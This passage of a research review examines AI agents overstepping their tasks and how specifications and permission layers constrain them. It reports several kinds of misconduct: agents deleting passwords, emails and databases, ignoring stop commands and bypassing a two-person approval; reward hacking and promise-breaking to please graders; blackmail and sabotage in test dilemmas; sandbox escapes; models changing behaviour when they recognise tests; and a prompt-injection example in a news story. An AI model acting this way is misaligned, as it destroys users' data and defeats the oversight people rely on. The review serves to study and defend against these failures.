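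In a larger experiment, reported in *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that stating the limits helps. They gave agents harmless jobs that didn't require going beyond the request. One job was to tidy a folder that held some rubbish, some project files and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of the four products they tested deleted the passwords.

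The researchers wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, which differed only in whether they stated what the agent had permission to do. In Claude Code, removing that statement raised the rate of overstepping from 0 to 17 percent with GLM-4.6, from 4 to 21 percent with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 4 to 16 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These figures probably overstate the usual effect. In a broader set of 500 scenarios, where other features varied too, removing the statement raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 points. Results on the smaller set also changed when Qu and colleagues regenerated it with a different random seed. MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the statement fell from 21 percent to 7 percent.

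The broader set shows how much the harness can matter. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model overstepped.

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7 | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| Codex CLI | 5.4 | 6.6 | 13.5 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4 | 10.0 | 13.1 |
| OpenHands | 1.1 | 0.2 | 4.5 |

Sonnet 4.6 was the worst of the three models in Claude Code and the best in Codex CLI, so the results don't support a general ranking of the models or a link between strength and restraint. Qu and colleagues attribute the low rates in OpenHands to the fact that it asks before continuing. The other products ran with their permission checks switched off, so the table doesn't show how they behave with those checks on.

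AuthorizationBench, by contrast, found almost no difference between harnesses, including OpenHands, with averages from 18.1 to 19.7 percent. The most likely reason is that the effect comes from how a harness handles permission rather than from the product itself, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately left every out-of-scope action open. Qu and colleagues' rates may also be somewhat too high, because a human reviewer agreed with only about three quarters of the oversteps their automatic rules flagged in a sample of 50 runs.

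### Reward hacking in newer models

An agent that stays within its permissions can still engage in reward hacking, and stronger models still do this. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness, as cited in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The model had looked for information about the hidden tests that would grade its work.

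One record doesn't establish a steady rise. A more capable model can find more flaws in a test, and investigators may also have become better at noticing cheating. Evidence from other models is hard to compare with METR's because it measures something different. Anthropic's evidence, for example, concerns awareness of a grader rather than cheating. It found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was representing a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one.

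Højmark and colleagues avoided having to compare different models by studying one model at different stages of training. They used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. The researchers created cases where what the developers wanted differed from what the grader rewarded, because a model following either one would otherwise behave the same way.

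Researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained two versions of each model copy on them. One version learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The early copy broke the promise 40 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late copy, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The odds show the change more clearly:

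$$\text{early: } \frac{0.40/0.60}{0.24/0.76} \approx 2 \qquad\qquad \text{late: } \frac{0.87/0.13}{0.09/0.91} \approx 68$$

Learning that the grader rewards finishing rather than honesty roughly doubled a model's odds of breaking a promise early in training and multiplied them by 68 late in training.

Højmark and colleagues have some evidence that the late copy had not simply become more responsive to anything it read. In a separate set of coding tests, they made the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law conflict on matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the model followed the grader more and more often, while its choices between the others changed comparatively little.

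The trend appeared on only some tasks, and the copies lacked the safety training that released models receive. The result shows that training for capability can make a model favor what its grader rewards, but not how well later training corrects this. Correcting it may be hard, because a model that tracks what its grader rewards can also learn what looks good to a safety grader.

### Why such a trait would spread

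No developer sets out to reward attention to the grader for its own sake. It can spread anyway if it tends to accompany answers that score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits in a population. Its simplest form is:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, $\bar{z}$ is the share of answers that have it, and $w$ is how strongly training reinforces an answer. Suppose training reinforces answers in proportion to their reward, and answers with the trait earn 0.6 on average while the rest earn 0.5. If 1 percent of answers initially have the trait, the share rises to 1.2 percent after one round and 49 percent after 25 rounds.

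A trait can spread during training without causing higher reward. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* made reward depend only on an action's hidden quality. A trait that was more common among good actions still spread, while one that was more common among bad actions declined. A trait that no action had at the start could not spread, however well it would have fitted the reward.

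Van der Weij and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, predict that with the same amount of computing power, training on more varied tasks should favour strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Suppose each training round on one type of task multiplies the odds of a trick specific to that type by 1.2, while every round on any type multiplies the odds of working out what the grader wants by 1.1. After 100 rounds on a single type, the trick's odds have grown by a factor of about 80 million and the general strategy's by about 14,000. If the 100 rounds are split equally among ten types, the odds of each type's trick grow only about sixfold, while the general strategy's still grow by a factor of about 14,000.

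*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, similarly found that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

But doing what the user meant is also a general strategy. Variety gives reward-seeking an advantage over tricks, but it gives reward-seeking an advantage over honest effort only where the grader rewards something the user didn't want. The argument therefore depends as much on the quality of graders as on scaling, and a toy model can't show how often graders in real training runs make such mistakes.

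### Consistent errors and erratic ones

A model that sides with its grader fails in a consistent direction. Many failures look more like accidents, with a different mistake on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance by giving models the same questions at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

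Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers use *error-incoherence* to mean the share of the total error that comes from variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3 on science questions, software repair and questions about safety.

The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more erratic its errors became. Even on the same question, longer attempts produced more erratic errors than shorter ones, though both were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but more erratic errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

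The measure is easy to misread because variance's share of the error can rise without the model behaving more erratically. In the software tasks, error was based on whether the code passed each of a set of tests. For a single test with pass rate $q$, the error is $1 - q$, which splits into a squared bias of $(1-q)^2$ and a variance of $q(1-q)$, so variance's share is $q$. If a model improves from passing 10 percent of the time to passing 90 percent, its error falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and its variance stays at 0.09, but variance's share of the error rises from 10 percent to 90 percent.

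Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, which leaves out most of the intent gap. They warn that when people train a model on a badly specified objective, the difference between that objective and the intended one could make up most of the error as other errors shrink. For example, a user who asks for a program to remove duplicates from a list may want every repeated number gone. A model that always keeps one copy of each number has no variance, but it gives this user the wrong program every time.

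Whether a model's errors come from bias or variance affects how well the software around it can correct them. Averaging several attempts reduces variance in proportion to their number but leaves bias unchanged. It would catch an agent that deletes the wrong file in one attempt out of ten, provided the attempts took place somewhere safe, but not an agent that always treats a question as permission to act. The models in this study date from 2025, so the balance of bias and variance may be different in current ones.

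### Where newer models overstep less

Some evidence from Anthropic suggests that the problem is shrinking. Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) that in controlled tests, the company's new model, Mythos 5.2, was less likely to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain an agent.

A loss of capability can't explain the improvement. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. So an agent can become more capable and overstep less. But the tests can't show whether capability or alignment training caused the improvement, because both usually change in a new model.

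Such tests may also make newer models look better than they are. Lim and Neo point out that capable models increasingly recognise artificial tests and change their behaviour in response.

Other comparisons show less progress. Anthropic rated Mythos 5's overall level of misaligned behaviour as low, but similar to Opus 4.8's. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many tests, but it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison of agents.

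### Training with reasons

The clearest way to isolate the effect of alignment training is to start from one model and change only what it learns about how to behave. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic did this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22 percent of cases.

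The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 percent. When the examples also had the AI explain its choice in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The good behaviour was the same in both sets, so the difference came from the explanations.

The next experiment used conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations are quite unlike the tests because the model itself is never tempted. Three million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of the lookalike dilemmas, which had cut the rate to about 1 percent. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader assessment of misbehaviour, as expected if it had learned something more general than the right answers to particular cases.

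Training a model on reasons apparently has little effect when the explanations are mediocre. In the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for it. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate was 19 percent, almost as bad as with no extra training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. With a large enough set, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. In smaller models, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. That training didn't include tasks that rewarded cheating, and the researchers say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack on such tasks. Blackmail is also a much more flagrant failure than archiving a few of Emily's emails, so the size of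 the effect may not carry over to ordinary questions of scope.

Alignment training therefore accounts for most of the improvement that these experiments can explain. Changing the alignment training on the same starting model cut serious misconduct from 22 percent to 3 percent, whereas extra reasoning with the same alignment training left overstepping unchanged. Continued training for capability alone made o3 more likely to side with its grader. Capability still helps when an agent oversteps because it misread the request, and it may also help indirectly, because a stronger model can write better training examples for the next one. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about whether the methods work better or worse as models become more capable.

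## Experiments on specifications and permissions kept outside the model

People can write down what they want or what they permit and have separate software check the agent's work against those statements, instead of training the model to stay within its instructions. If a better model would get the same results without this software, the software is only a temporary aid, like the planners that stronger models made unnecessary.

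### From examples to proofs

Lahiri explains that checkable specifications differ in how much of a program's behaviour they constrain. Suppose a programmer wants a function that finds the numbers two lists have in common. A *test* gives one input and its right answer, such as the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] and the answer [2, 3]. A *contract* states a condition that every answer must meet, and the program can check it each time it runs. In a language such as Dafny, a program called a verifier can prove that the condition holds for all possible inputs.

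A description of a program written in a *domain-specific language* can be complete enough for a compiler to generate the program from it. 3DGen uses AI agents to translate the prose of internet standards into such a language. A compiler has turned the results into provably correct code for reading 20 network formats.

Each step covers more behaviour and demands more of whoever writes the specification. A wrong test misjudges one input, but if the description used at the last step is wrong, the result is a wrong program with a proof that it matches the description.

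### Choosing between programs by example

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, which uses tests to find out what a programmer means. For example, a programmer might ask for a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". A language model writes many candidate programs and many possible tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. Some candidates return true for "aa_bb_cc" and others return false, because the request doesn't say whether three sequences are allowed. TiCoder asks the programmer whether true is the right result. If the programmer says no, TiCoder drops every candidate that returned true, then asks about another input. The programmer ends up with a shorter list of programs and a set of approved tests that can also check later versions.

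To save questions, TiCoder prefers tests that divide the candidates evenly. If $n_+$ candidates pass a test and $n_-$ fail it, the test's score is:

$$\frac{\min(n_+, n_-)}{\max(n_+, n_-)}$$

A test that splits the candidates evenly scores 1 and removes half of them whatever the answer, so five such questions would cut 100 candidates to about three. But if every candidate shares the same misreading, every test scores 0, and TiCoder has no disagreement on which to base its questions. A stronger model whose candidates reliably follow one reading could make such shared misreadings more common.

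Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried the method with 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia. Each did three short tasks, with a different assistant for each, and had to pick out the correct program from the suggestions, if there was one. They judged correctly 40 percent of the time with a plain list of five suggestions, and 84 percent of the time when they first accepted or rejected two proposed test results. That is roughly six right answers out of 15 in the first case and twelve or thirteen in the second. The programmers also reported less mental effort when they checked test results first, and took no longer.

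A third assistant asked the programmers to write the expected result themselves. They then judged correctly 64 percent of the time, but the study was so small that the difference from 40 percent could be chance. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown that answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also accept 3 if TiCoder proposed it. Such a mistake makes TiCoder drop every correct program.

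The researchers also measured how much the method helps models of different strengths. For each problem, they used the known correct program to answer up to five questions. The table gives the percentage of short Python problems that each model's top suggestion solved.

| Model | Alone | With five answers | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | 14.9 | 53.7 | 38.8 | 46 |
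| text-davinci-003 | 49.2 | 78.1 | 28.9 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.9 | 79.0 | 17.1 | 45 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 69.8 | 83.1 | 13.3 | 44 |

The gain in points shrinks as the models improve, as the scaling argument predicts. The share of failures removed shows no clear trend and was still 44 percent for GPT-4-turbo. Some of the improvement may come from generating 100 programs and ranking them, which could help even without a user. Real users would also make mistakes that the simulated user did not.

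Giving a model the specification does not enforce it. When Fakhoury and colleagues put all of a problem's grading tests in the prompt, GPT-4's first program still failed about 19 percent of the time. A current agent would probably run the tests and repair its program, but it would then be relying on a check outside the model.

*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) helps separate two benefits of a written specification. On three sets of larger programming tasks, models wrote better code when they first turned the request into a requirements document, even without new information from the user. The code improved further when they could question the user.

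### Conditions that catch real bugs

Models can also write contracts. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) tested how well three models could turn descriptions of Python functions into *postconditions*, which are conditions that a function's result must meet. A postcondition counted as correct if the reference program met it on every test. Since a correct postcondition such as "the result is a number" may exclude almost nothing, the researchers also measured what share of faulty programs each correct postcondition rejected.

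| Model | Correct postconditions (%) | Faulty programs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| StarChat | 21 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 63 | 85 |

More capable models did better on both measures, which favours the view that scaling closes the gap, although three models from 2023 are a small sample. A gain on one measure can also come with a loss on the other. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for simpler postconditions that covered only one aspect of a function, 77 percent were correct, but these postconditions rejected only 52 percent of faulty programs.

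Endres and colleagues then tested postconditions written by StarChat and GPT-4 on 525 historical bugs in large Java projects. Across all models and prompts, the postconditions caught 64 bugs, or about 12 percent. The best single combination of model and prompt caught 47, or 9 percent. In one case, the documentation for a text formatter gave the number of characters to display per line, but the code sometimes produced longer lines. Without seeing the faulty code, GPT-4 wrote a check on line length that caught the bug.

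The documentation mattered because it was evidence, separate from the program, of the intended behaviour. An older tool, Daikon, infers conditions by observing what a program does, so it can easily record a bug as normal behaviour. The researchers tried it on 101 of the bugs. Its conditions exposed three, but in two of those cases the conditions were incorrect.

A developer using the generated postconditions would get many false alarms. At best, 39 percent of GPT-4's postconditions for the Java projects were correct. Many of the others did not compile, and some failed on the repaired program. Endres and colleagues could identify the correct ones because they had the repaired program, which a developer looking for an unknown bug would not have.

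Better models should reduce these errors, but the programmer still has to choose between readings of an ambiguous request. Given the request to remove duplicates, GPT-4 wrote one postcondition for each reading.

### Proved and still wrong

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, examined a contract that GPT-4 had written in Dafny for finding the common elements of two lists, $a$ and $b$. The contract says that the result contains no repeats and that:

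$$\forall x:\; x \in \text{result} \Rightarrow (x \in a \wedge x \in b)$$

The contract requires every item in the result to be in both lists. An empty list meets this condition because it has no items, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass a complete proof. Human reviewers had still given the contract their highest rating, "strong".

Lahiri built a tool that finds such flaws by testing the specification. It starts from an example with a known answer. The lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10 have 4 and 5 in common, and the contract correctly allows that answer. The tool then alters the answer and checks whether the contract rules out the altered version. The contract ruled out 6 but allowed 4 alone and 5 alone, and it scored 0.6 out of 1. The remedy is to replace the one-way arrow with a two-way one:

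$$\forall x:\; x \in \text{result} \Leftrightarrow (x \in a \wedge x \in b)$$

Now anything in both lists must also be in the result, so an empty list passes only when the lists have nothing in common.

The tool could handle 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. It exposed at least two more that reviewers had rated too highly. One was meant to define the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so an answer of one million would often satisfy it. The tool also depends on correct examples, and in three problems the examples were wrong, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

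Models have since become much better at writing proofs. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes how Claude Code writes and verifies Dafny versions of published algorithms. But the specifications can still be wrong. The test problems in *AuXSpec* (2026), a benchmark for turning descriptions into specifications, contained 14 specification errors. A researcher found nine of them only by comparing the specifications with the descriptions by hand, after the team had already proved a theorem about each of the nine wrong statements.

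*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) concludes that human review is not dependable either. People may do better with concrete examples than with formulas, which would explain why TiCoder's questions helped. Reviewers of the common-elements contract might have noticed the problem at once if someone had asked them whether an empty list was a valid answer.

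### Rules that users write themselves

A permission layer only has to stop the agent from taking certain actions without the user's agreement, so it doesn't need to know the right result. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three versions of such a layer in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 scripted actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and the other seven went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

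One group approved or refused every action. Another group decided only on actions that a model had flagged in advance. The last group wrote rules before the day began. For spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, they chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User-written rules |
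|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked (%) | 59.6 | 53.9 | 39.6 |
| Decisions during the day | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules (seconds) | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The rules blocked the fewest actions beyond the task. After statistical adjustment, their rate was 20 points lower than that of individual approval, with a confidence interval from 8 to 32. The difference from model review was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of decisions, but the time saved was small enough to be due to chance. The savings might grow with use, since people write the rules only once.

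Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask first," so most of the rules left the decision to them. Of the 148 actions beyond the task that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 themselves. They approved 67 percent of such requests, compared with 40 percent in the group that reviewed every request. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because people with firm rules never saw some of the requests. But the blocking rates in the table include everyone, so this can't explain the overall result. Yan could not determine why people with rules approved more.

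Whether these approvals were failures is debatable. The principal is entitled to enlarge a task, and someone who likes the idea of a lounge pass has authorised it by saying yes. On this view the permission layer worked, since none of the seven actions went ahead without an approval or a rule that allowed it. However, participants in the rules group approved 24 of the 56 requests to do things they had earlier said the assistant should never do. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, or not have been paying much attention in a simulation with no real money.

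The result also suggests that experiments with simulated users overstate how well asking the user protects a task's original scope, because asking protects it only if the user wants to keep to it. The simulated user in AuthorizationBench refused every proposal outside the task, while Yan's participants often said yes.

A good model might do part of this job better than people did. The reviewing model, Claude Sonnet 5, flagged all seven actions beyond the task, and blocking them would have prevented all seven. But it also flagged three required actions, and its choices suggest that it was partly reacting to risk. It flagged every purchase and deletion, whether or not the task called for it. It distinguished required actions from unrequested ones only among messages and calls, where it let three required ones through and flagged the two that nobody had requested.

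Rules kept outside the agent still need interpretation, because someone or something has to decide which tools count as "spending money". Yan built software that does this with a model that reads each tool's name and description. For "never" rules, the software allowed 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4 percent of those it should have allowed. The user study avoided these errors by setting the categories in advance.

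### A proposal for specification infrastructure

Companies would need more than four broad rules. In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) propose that domain experts write specifications, which software would turn into live checks, evaluation criteria and alerts. Each specification would have an owner and a history of changes, and the log entry for each blocked action would include the rule that blocked it. Specifications from different teams would also have to use terms the same way and not contradict each other when combined.

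One of their sample specifications, for a travel agent, keeps the total charges in a session within the user's budget, whatever the agent tries to do. The three hotel bookings in Lyon went through because there was no shared limit like this.

The rule in their main example is harder to enforce. An attacker hides an instruction in a news story, and an assistant that summarises news for a financial firm drafts an email advising a client to wire money. Kumar and Jha would add a rule that news may inform a summary but may not lead to recommendations to act. They say the rule would take two lines and compile to a runtime check. But deciding whether a sentence recommends an action requires understanding it, so the check would probably need another language model, with errors of its own. Somebody would also have to think of the rule before the attack.

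The proposal comes with a prototype, CARMA, for agents that load data into company databases. Kumar and Jha have built some parts, including the log and the store of specifications, and are still working on others, such as detecting conflicts between rules. They report no measurements and say they have not validated any component. They chose a favourable field, because database engineers have spent decades writing down what correct data looks like. CARMA shows that parts of the design can be built, but it does not yet show that they prevent failures or that ordinary experts can write good rules.

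### Larger systems and unsettled users

Most of the measured results come from short functions or short scripts of actions. Large programs have many parts that run at once and change shared data, and Lahiri notes that it isn't obvious what postconditions some of them should have. Most programming also changes existing code, so a specification has to cover the new behaviour and everything that should stay the same. TiCoder would need many versions of a large program to find disagreements, which would be expensive.

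*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) describes a somewhat larger project, an online banking system, but its proofs cover only the specification, not the code the AI generated from it. One person wrote the specification and judged the results, and there was no comparison group. Banking also suits the method unusually well because it has simple rules, such as that a transfer must not create or destroy money.

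None of these experiments properly tests people who don't know what they want. Fakhoury and colleagues gave their programmers a description of the intended function and answered questions about it, and their simulated user always knew the right answer. Yan's participants come closer, because they judged two examples in each category before writing their rules, and in 66 of 140 cases they gave different answers to the two. "Ask first" may have been a sensible choice for people with no general preference to write down. They might have settled on firmer rules after weeks of seeing what the assistant did, but the average participant spent about 11 minutes on the study.

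## What deployed systems show

People can come to trust an assistant more than they should after watching it do well for weeks. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, had used an agent called OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. In February 2026 she ran it on her real inbox, and it started deleting her email without asking.

### The inbox

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about the case and describes her screenshot. Yue had asked the agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software replaces a long record with a shorter summary so the agent can keep working. Yue said the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

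The agent then began deleting in bulk. In a note in one of its commands, it proposed to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", apart from messages on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then again to stop in capital letters, but it kept issuing commands. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and shut it down. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

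The wording of the request explains little of the failure. Yue asked for suggestions and explicitly told the agent to wait, so a system that understood English better would have learned nothing more from the sentence. But another instruction may have conflicted with it. In replies quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. She might have missed one, but she hadn't determined whether she had.

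Memory is the most likely cause, because the main known change between the weeks of success and the failure was the size of the inbox. Krentsel and colleagues would call this a model gap, since Yue had tested the agent under easier conditions than those of actual use. She called it a "rookie mistake". Her explanation is still an inference, which could be confirmed only by checking whether the compacted summary left out the rule. If the rule was missing, a stronger model might have written a better summary or not needed one so soon. A few lines of code that copied the user's instructions word for word into every summary would also have kept the rule.

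But a lost rule doesn't explain everything the agent did. If it had forgotten only the instruction to wait, it would still have had a request for suggestions and should have sent Yue a list. Perhaps the summary had shortened the request to something like "clear out old email", or perhaps the agent went beyond a task it still had on record. Yue's messages also restated the limit after the compaction, but the screenshot doesn't show whether the model received them during its run. If it read them and carried on, it was at fault, whatever it had forgotten earlier. If the software held them back until the run ended, the model had no chance to obey.

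Yue also failed to stop the agent from her phone, where she could only send it more messages. A message works only if the agent reads and follows it, while shutting down the program works regardless. A permission limit would have protected her email better than either method, because an agent that could read email but not delete it could at worst have sent her a bad list, no matter what it forgot or ignored.

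Afterwards the agent apologised and saved a "hard rule" to its memory to get approval before acting. That may make it less likely to forget, but the agent still has to read and follow the rule, and the rule wouldn't help anyone use a phone to stop it.

These distinctions are easily lost when other people record the case. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) attributes the deletions to the agent "ignoring a critical safety rule", but Yue said the agent no longer had the rule. A count of disobedient agents based on such summaries would include this one, perhaps wrongly.

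### Limits in text and limits in software

The best-known earlier case happened in July 2025, when a coding agent made by Replit deleted a business's live database. Wang and colleagues recount that the business's founder had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated it several times. The agent later reported that it had deleted the database "without permission during an active code and action freeze".

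An agent's ability to state a rule it has just broken is weaker evidence than it seems that understanding and obedience are separate. A model can describe its violation accurately by rereading the conversation, whatever role the rule played when it acted. As in Yue's case, the ban existed only as text in a conversation, while the agent's access to the data allowed it to do what the text forbade.

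Limits outside the conversation can also fail. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to its live cloud systems. In December 2025 an engineer assigned a bug to the company's Kiro agent, which inherited the engineer's elevated access and bypassed the second approval. The agent deleted the environment it was working in to rebuild it, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. In another case, a coding agent had a digital key that the company PocketOS used to manage web domains. Nobody had noticed that the key could also delete live data. The agent used it to delete the database and its backups in about nine seconds.

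A more careful agent might have held back in both cases, and better-designed permissions would have stopped the agent regardless of how careful it was. These cases therefore support permission limits only when someone has checked what the limits allow.

### What users complain about

Single cases like these can't show what usually goes wrong. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws on 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers looked for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user hadn't expected. They excluded outages, general complaints and cases where the agent lacked skill, such as failing to solve a coding problem.

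They read posts until they had 15 failures from each community and sorted those 120 into categories. A language model then searched larger samples for kinds of failure they had missed, which brought the number of categories to 23. The model labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In a check against 95 posts that two researchers had labelled by hand, about 95 percent of the model's labels were right, but it missed roughly a third of the failures. The table gives the two most common categories and the three most relevant to scope and clarification.

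| What the agent did | Reports | Share of reported failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4 |
| Broke an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0 |
| Acted outside the task | 498 | 7.5 |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2 |
| Asked when it should have carried on | 81 | 1.2 |

User reports of agents that failed to ask outnumbered reports of agents that asked needlessly by more than three to one. This does not show that agents should simply ask more, because people have more reason to post about a deleted folder than about a pointless question, and the 73 experienced users the researchers surveyed rated needless asking among the least serious failures.

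The survey indicates how much the posts leave out. Each participant read descriptions of five kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced them. The resulting ranking had essentially no correlation with the ranking on Reddit. Of the 16 people asked about flattery and excessive apology, 13 had experienced it, yet none of the 73 participants had mentioned it when asked at the start to recall a failure. Participants also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. If they are right, both the posts and the survey miss some of these failures.

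Over the 18 months, the share of failures in which agents broke instructions or departed from plans fell from 31 to 21 percent, which suggests that scaling helps. Over much the same period, Tang and colleagues found that broken constraints made up a growing share of the breakdowns in their coding logs. These findings are compatible because the shares are of different totals. If 31 of 100 reports concern disobedience and users then file 50 more about agents that keep running uselessly, the share falls to 21 percent without any agent becoming more obedient. Mittal and colleagues found that complaints about wasted time and resources did make up a growing share. They suggest that models got better at following instructions and that users responded by giving them larger jobs, in which waste is easier to notice.

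That explanation is plausible but can't be confirmed from the posts. Over those months, companies released new models, changed the harnesses around them and gave agents more to do, often all in the same product update. A user who complains less in 2026 may have a better model, a tool that now requires confirmation before deleting things, or lower expectations.

### Nearly 700 incidents

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues published an analysis of 695 incidents that somebody had found serious or strange enough to document, taken from two public databases. They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could count under several. They also recorded whether a person was involved in each of the system's contributions (low autonomy) or the system took the lead between check-ins (high autonomy).

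In the most common kind, with 261 incidents, a system went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In 60 incidents people could see the failure but had no real chance to prevent its effects, and 54 of those involved high autonomy. In another 42, including Yue's, somebody tried to stop the system or take over and couldn't.

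All 12 kinds occurred at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that failures depend more on how a company sets up a system, including when people are involved and what they can undo, than on the model's skill. A version of Operator that could only report prices would only have listed eggs, however badly it misread the request.

The egg example is convincing, but the 695 incidents don't test the general claim. A test would run the same model on the same task in different set-ups, and public reports seldom describe the set-up well enough for even a rough comparison. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so they involve newer models as well as more freedom. The experiments by Qu and colleagues are better evidence because they found that a single model overstepped far more often in some harnesses than in others.

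The collection also covers more than its title suggests. About two thirds of the incidents involved systems with little autonomy, and many concern chatbots or image tools. In one of the 261 cases of overreach, an image program lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional photograph. The program did something she hadn't asked for, but the case has little to do with whether an agent needs an approval step.

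### Why neither study gives a failure rate

A reader could easily take the 7.5 percent in the Reddit study to mean that agents overstep in 7.5 percent of tasks. It means that 7.5 percent of the failures found in the posts were oversteps. If $N$ is the number of tasks people gave to agents, $f$ the share in which the agent overstepped, $d$ the chance that the user noticed and $r$ the chance that they wrote about it, the expected number of reports is:

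$$R = N \times f \times d \times r$$

The posts give only $R$, the number of reports, which is 498. If users notice and report one overstep in every 1,000, there were about 498,000 oversteps. That would be about 5 percent of tasks if users had delegated 10 million, and about 0.05 percent if they had delegated a billion. The posts give no reason to prefer either figure, because hardly anyone posts about a task that an agent did correctly.

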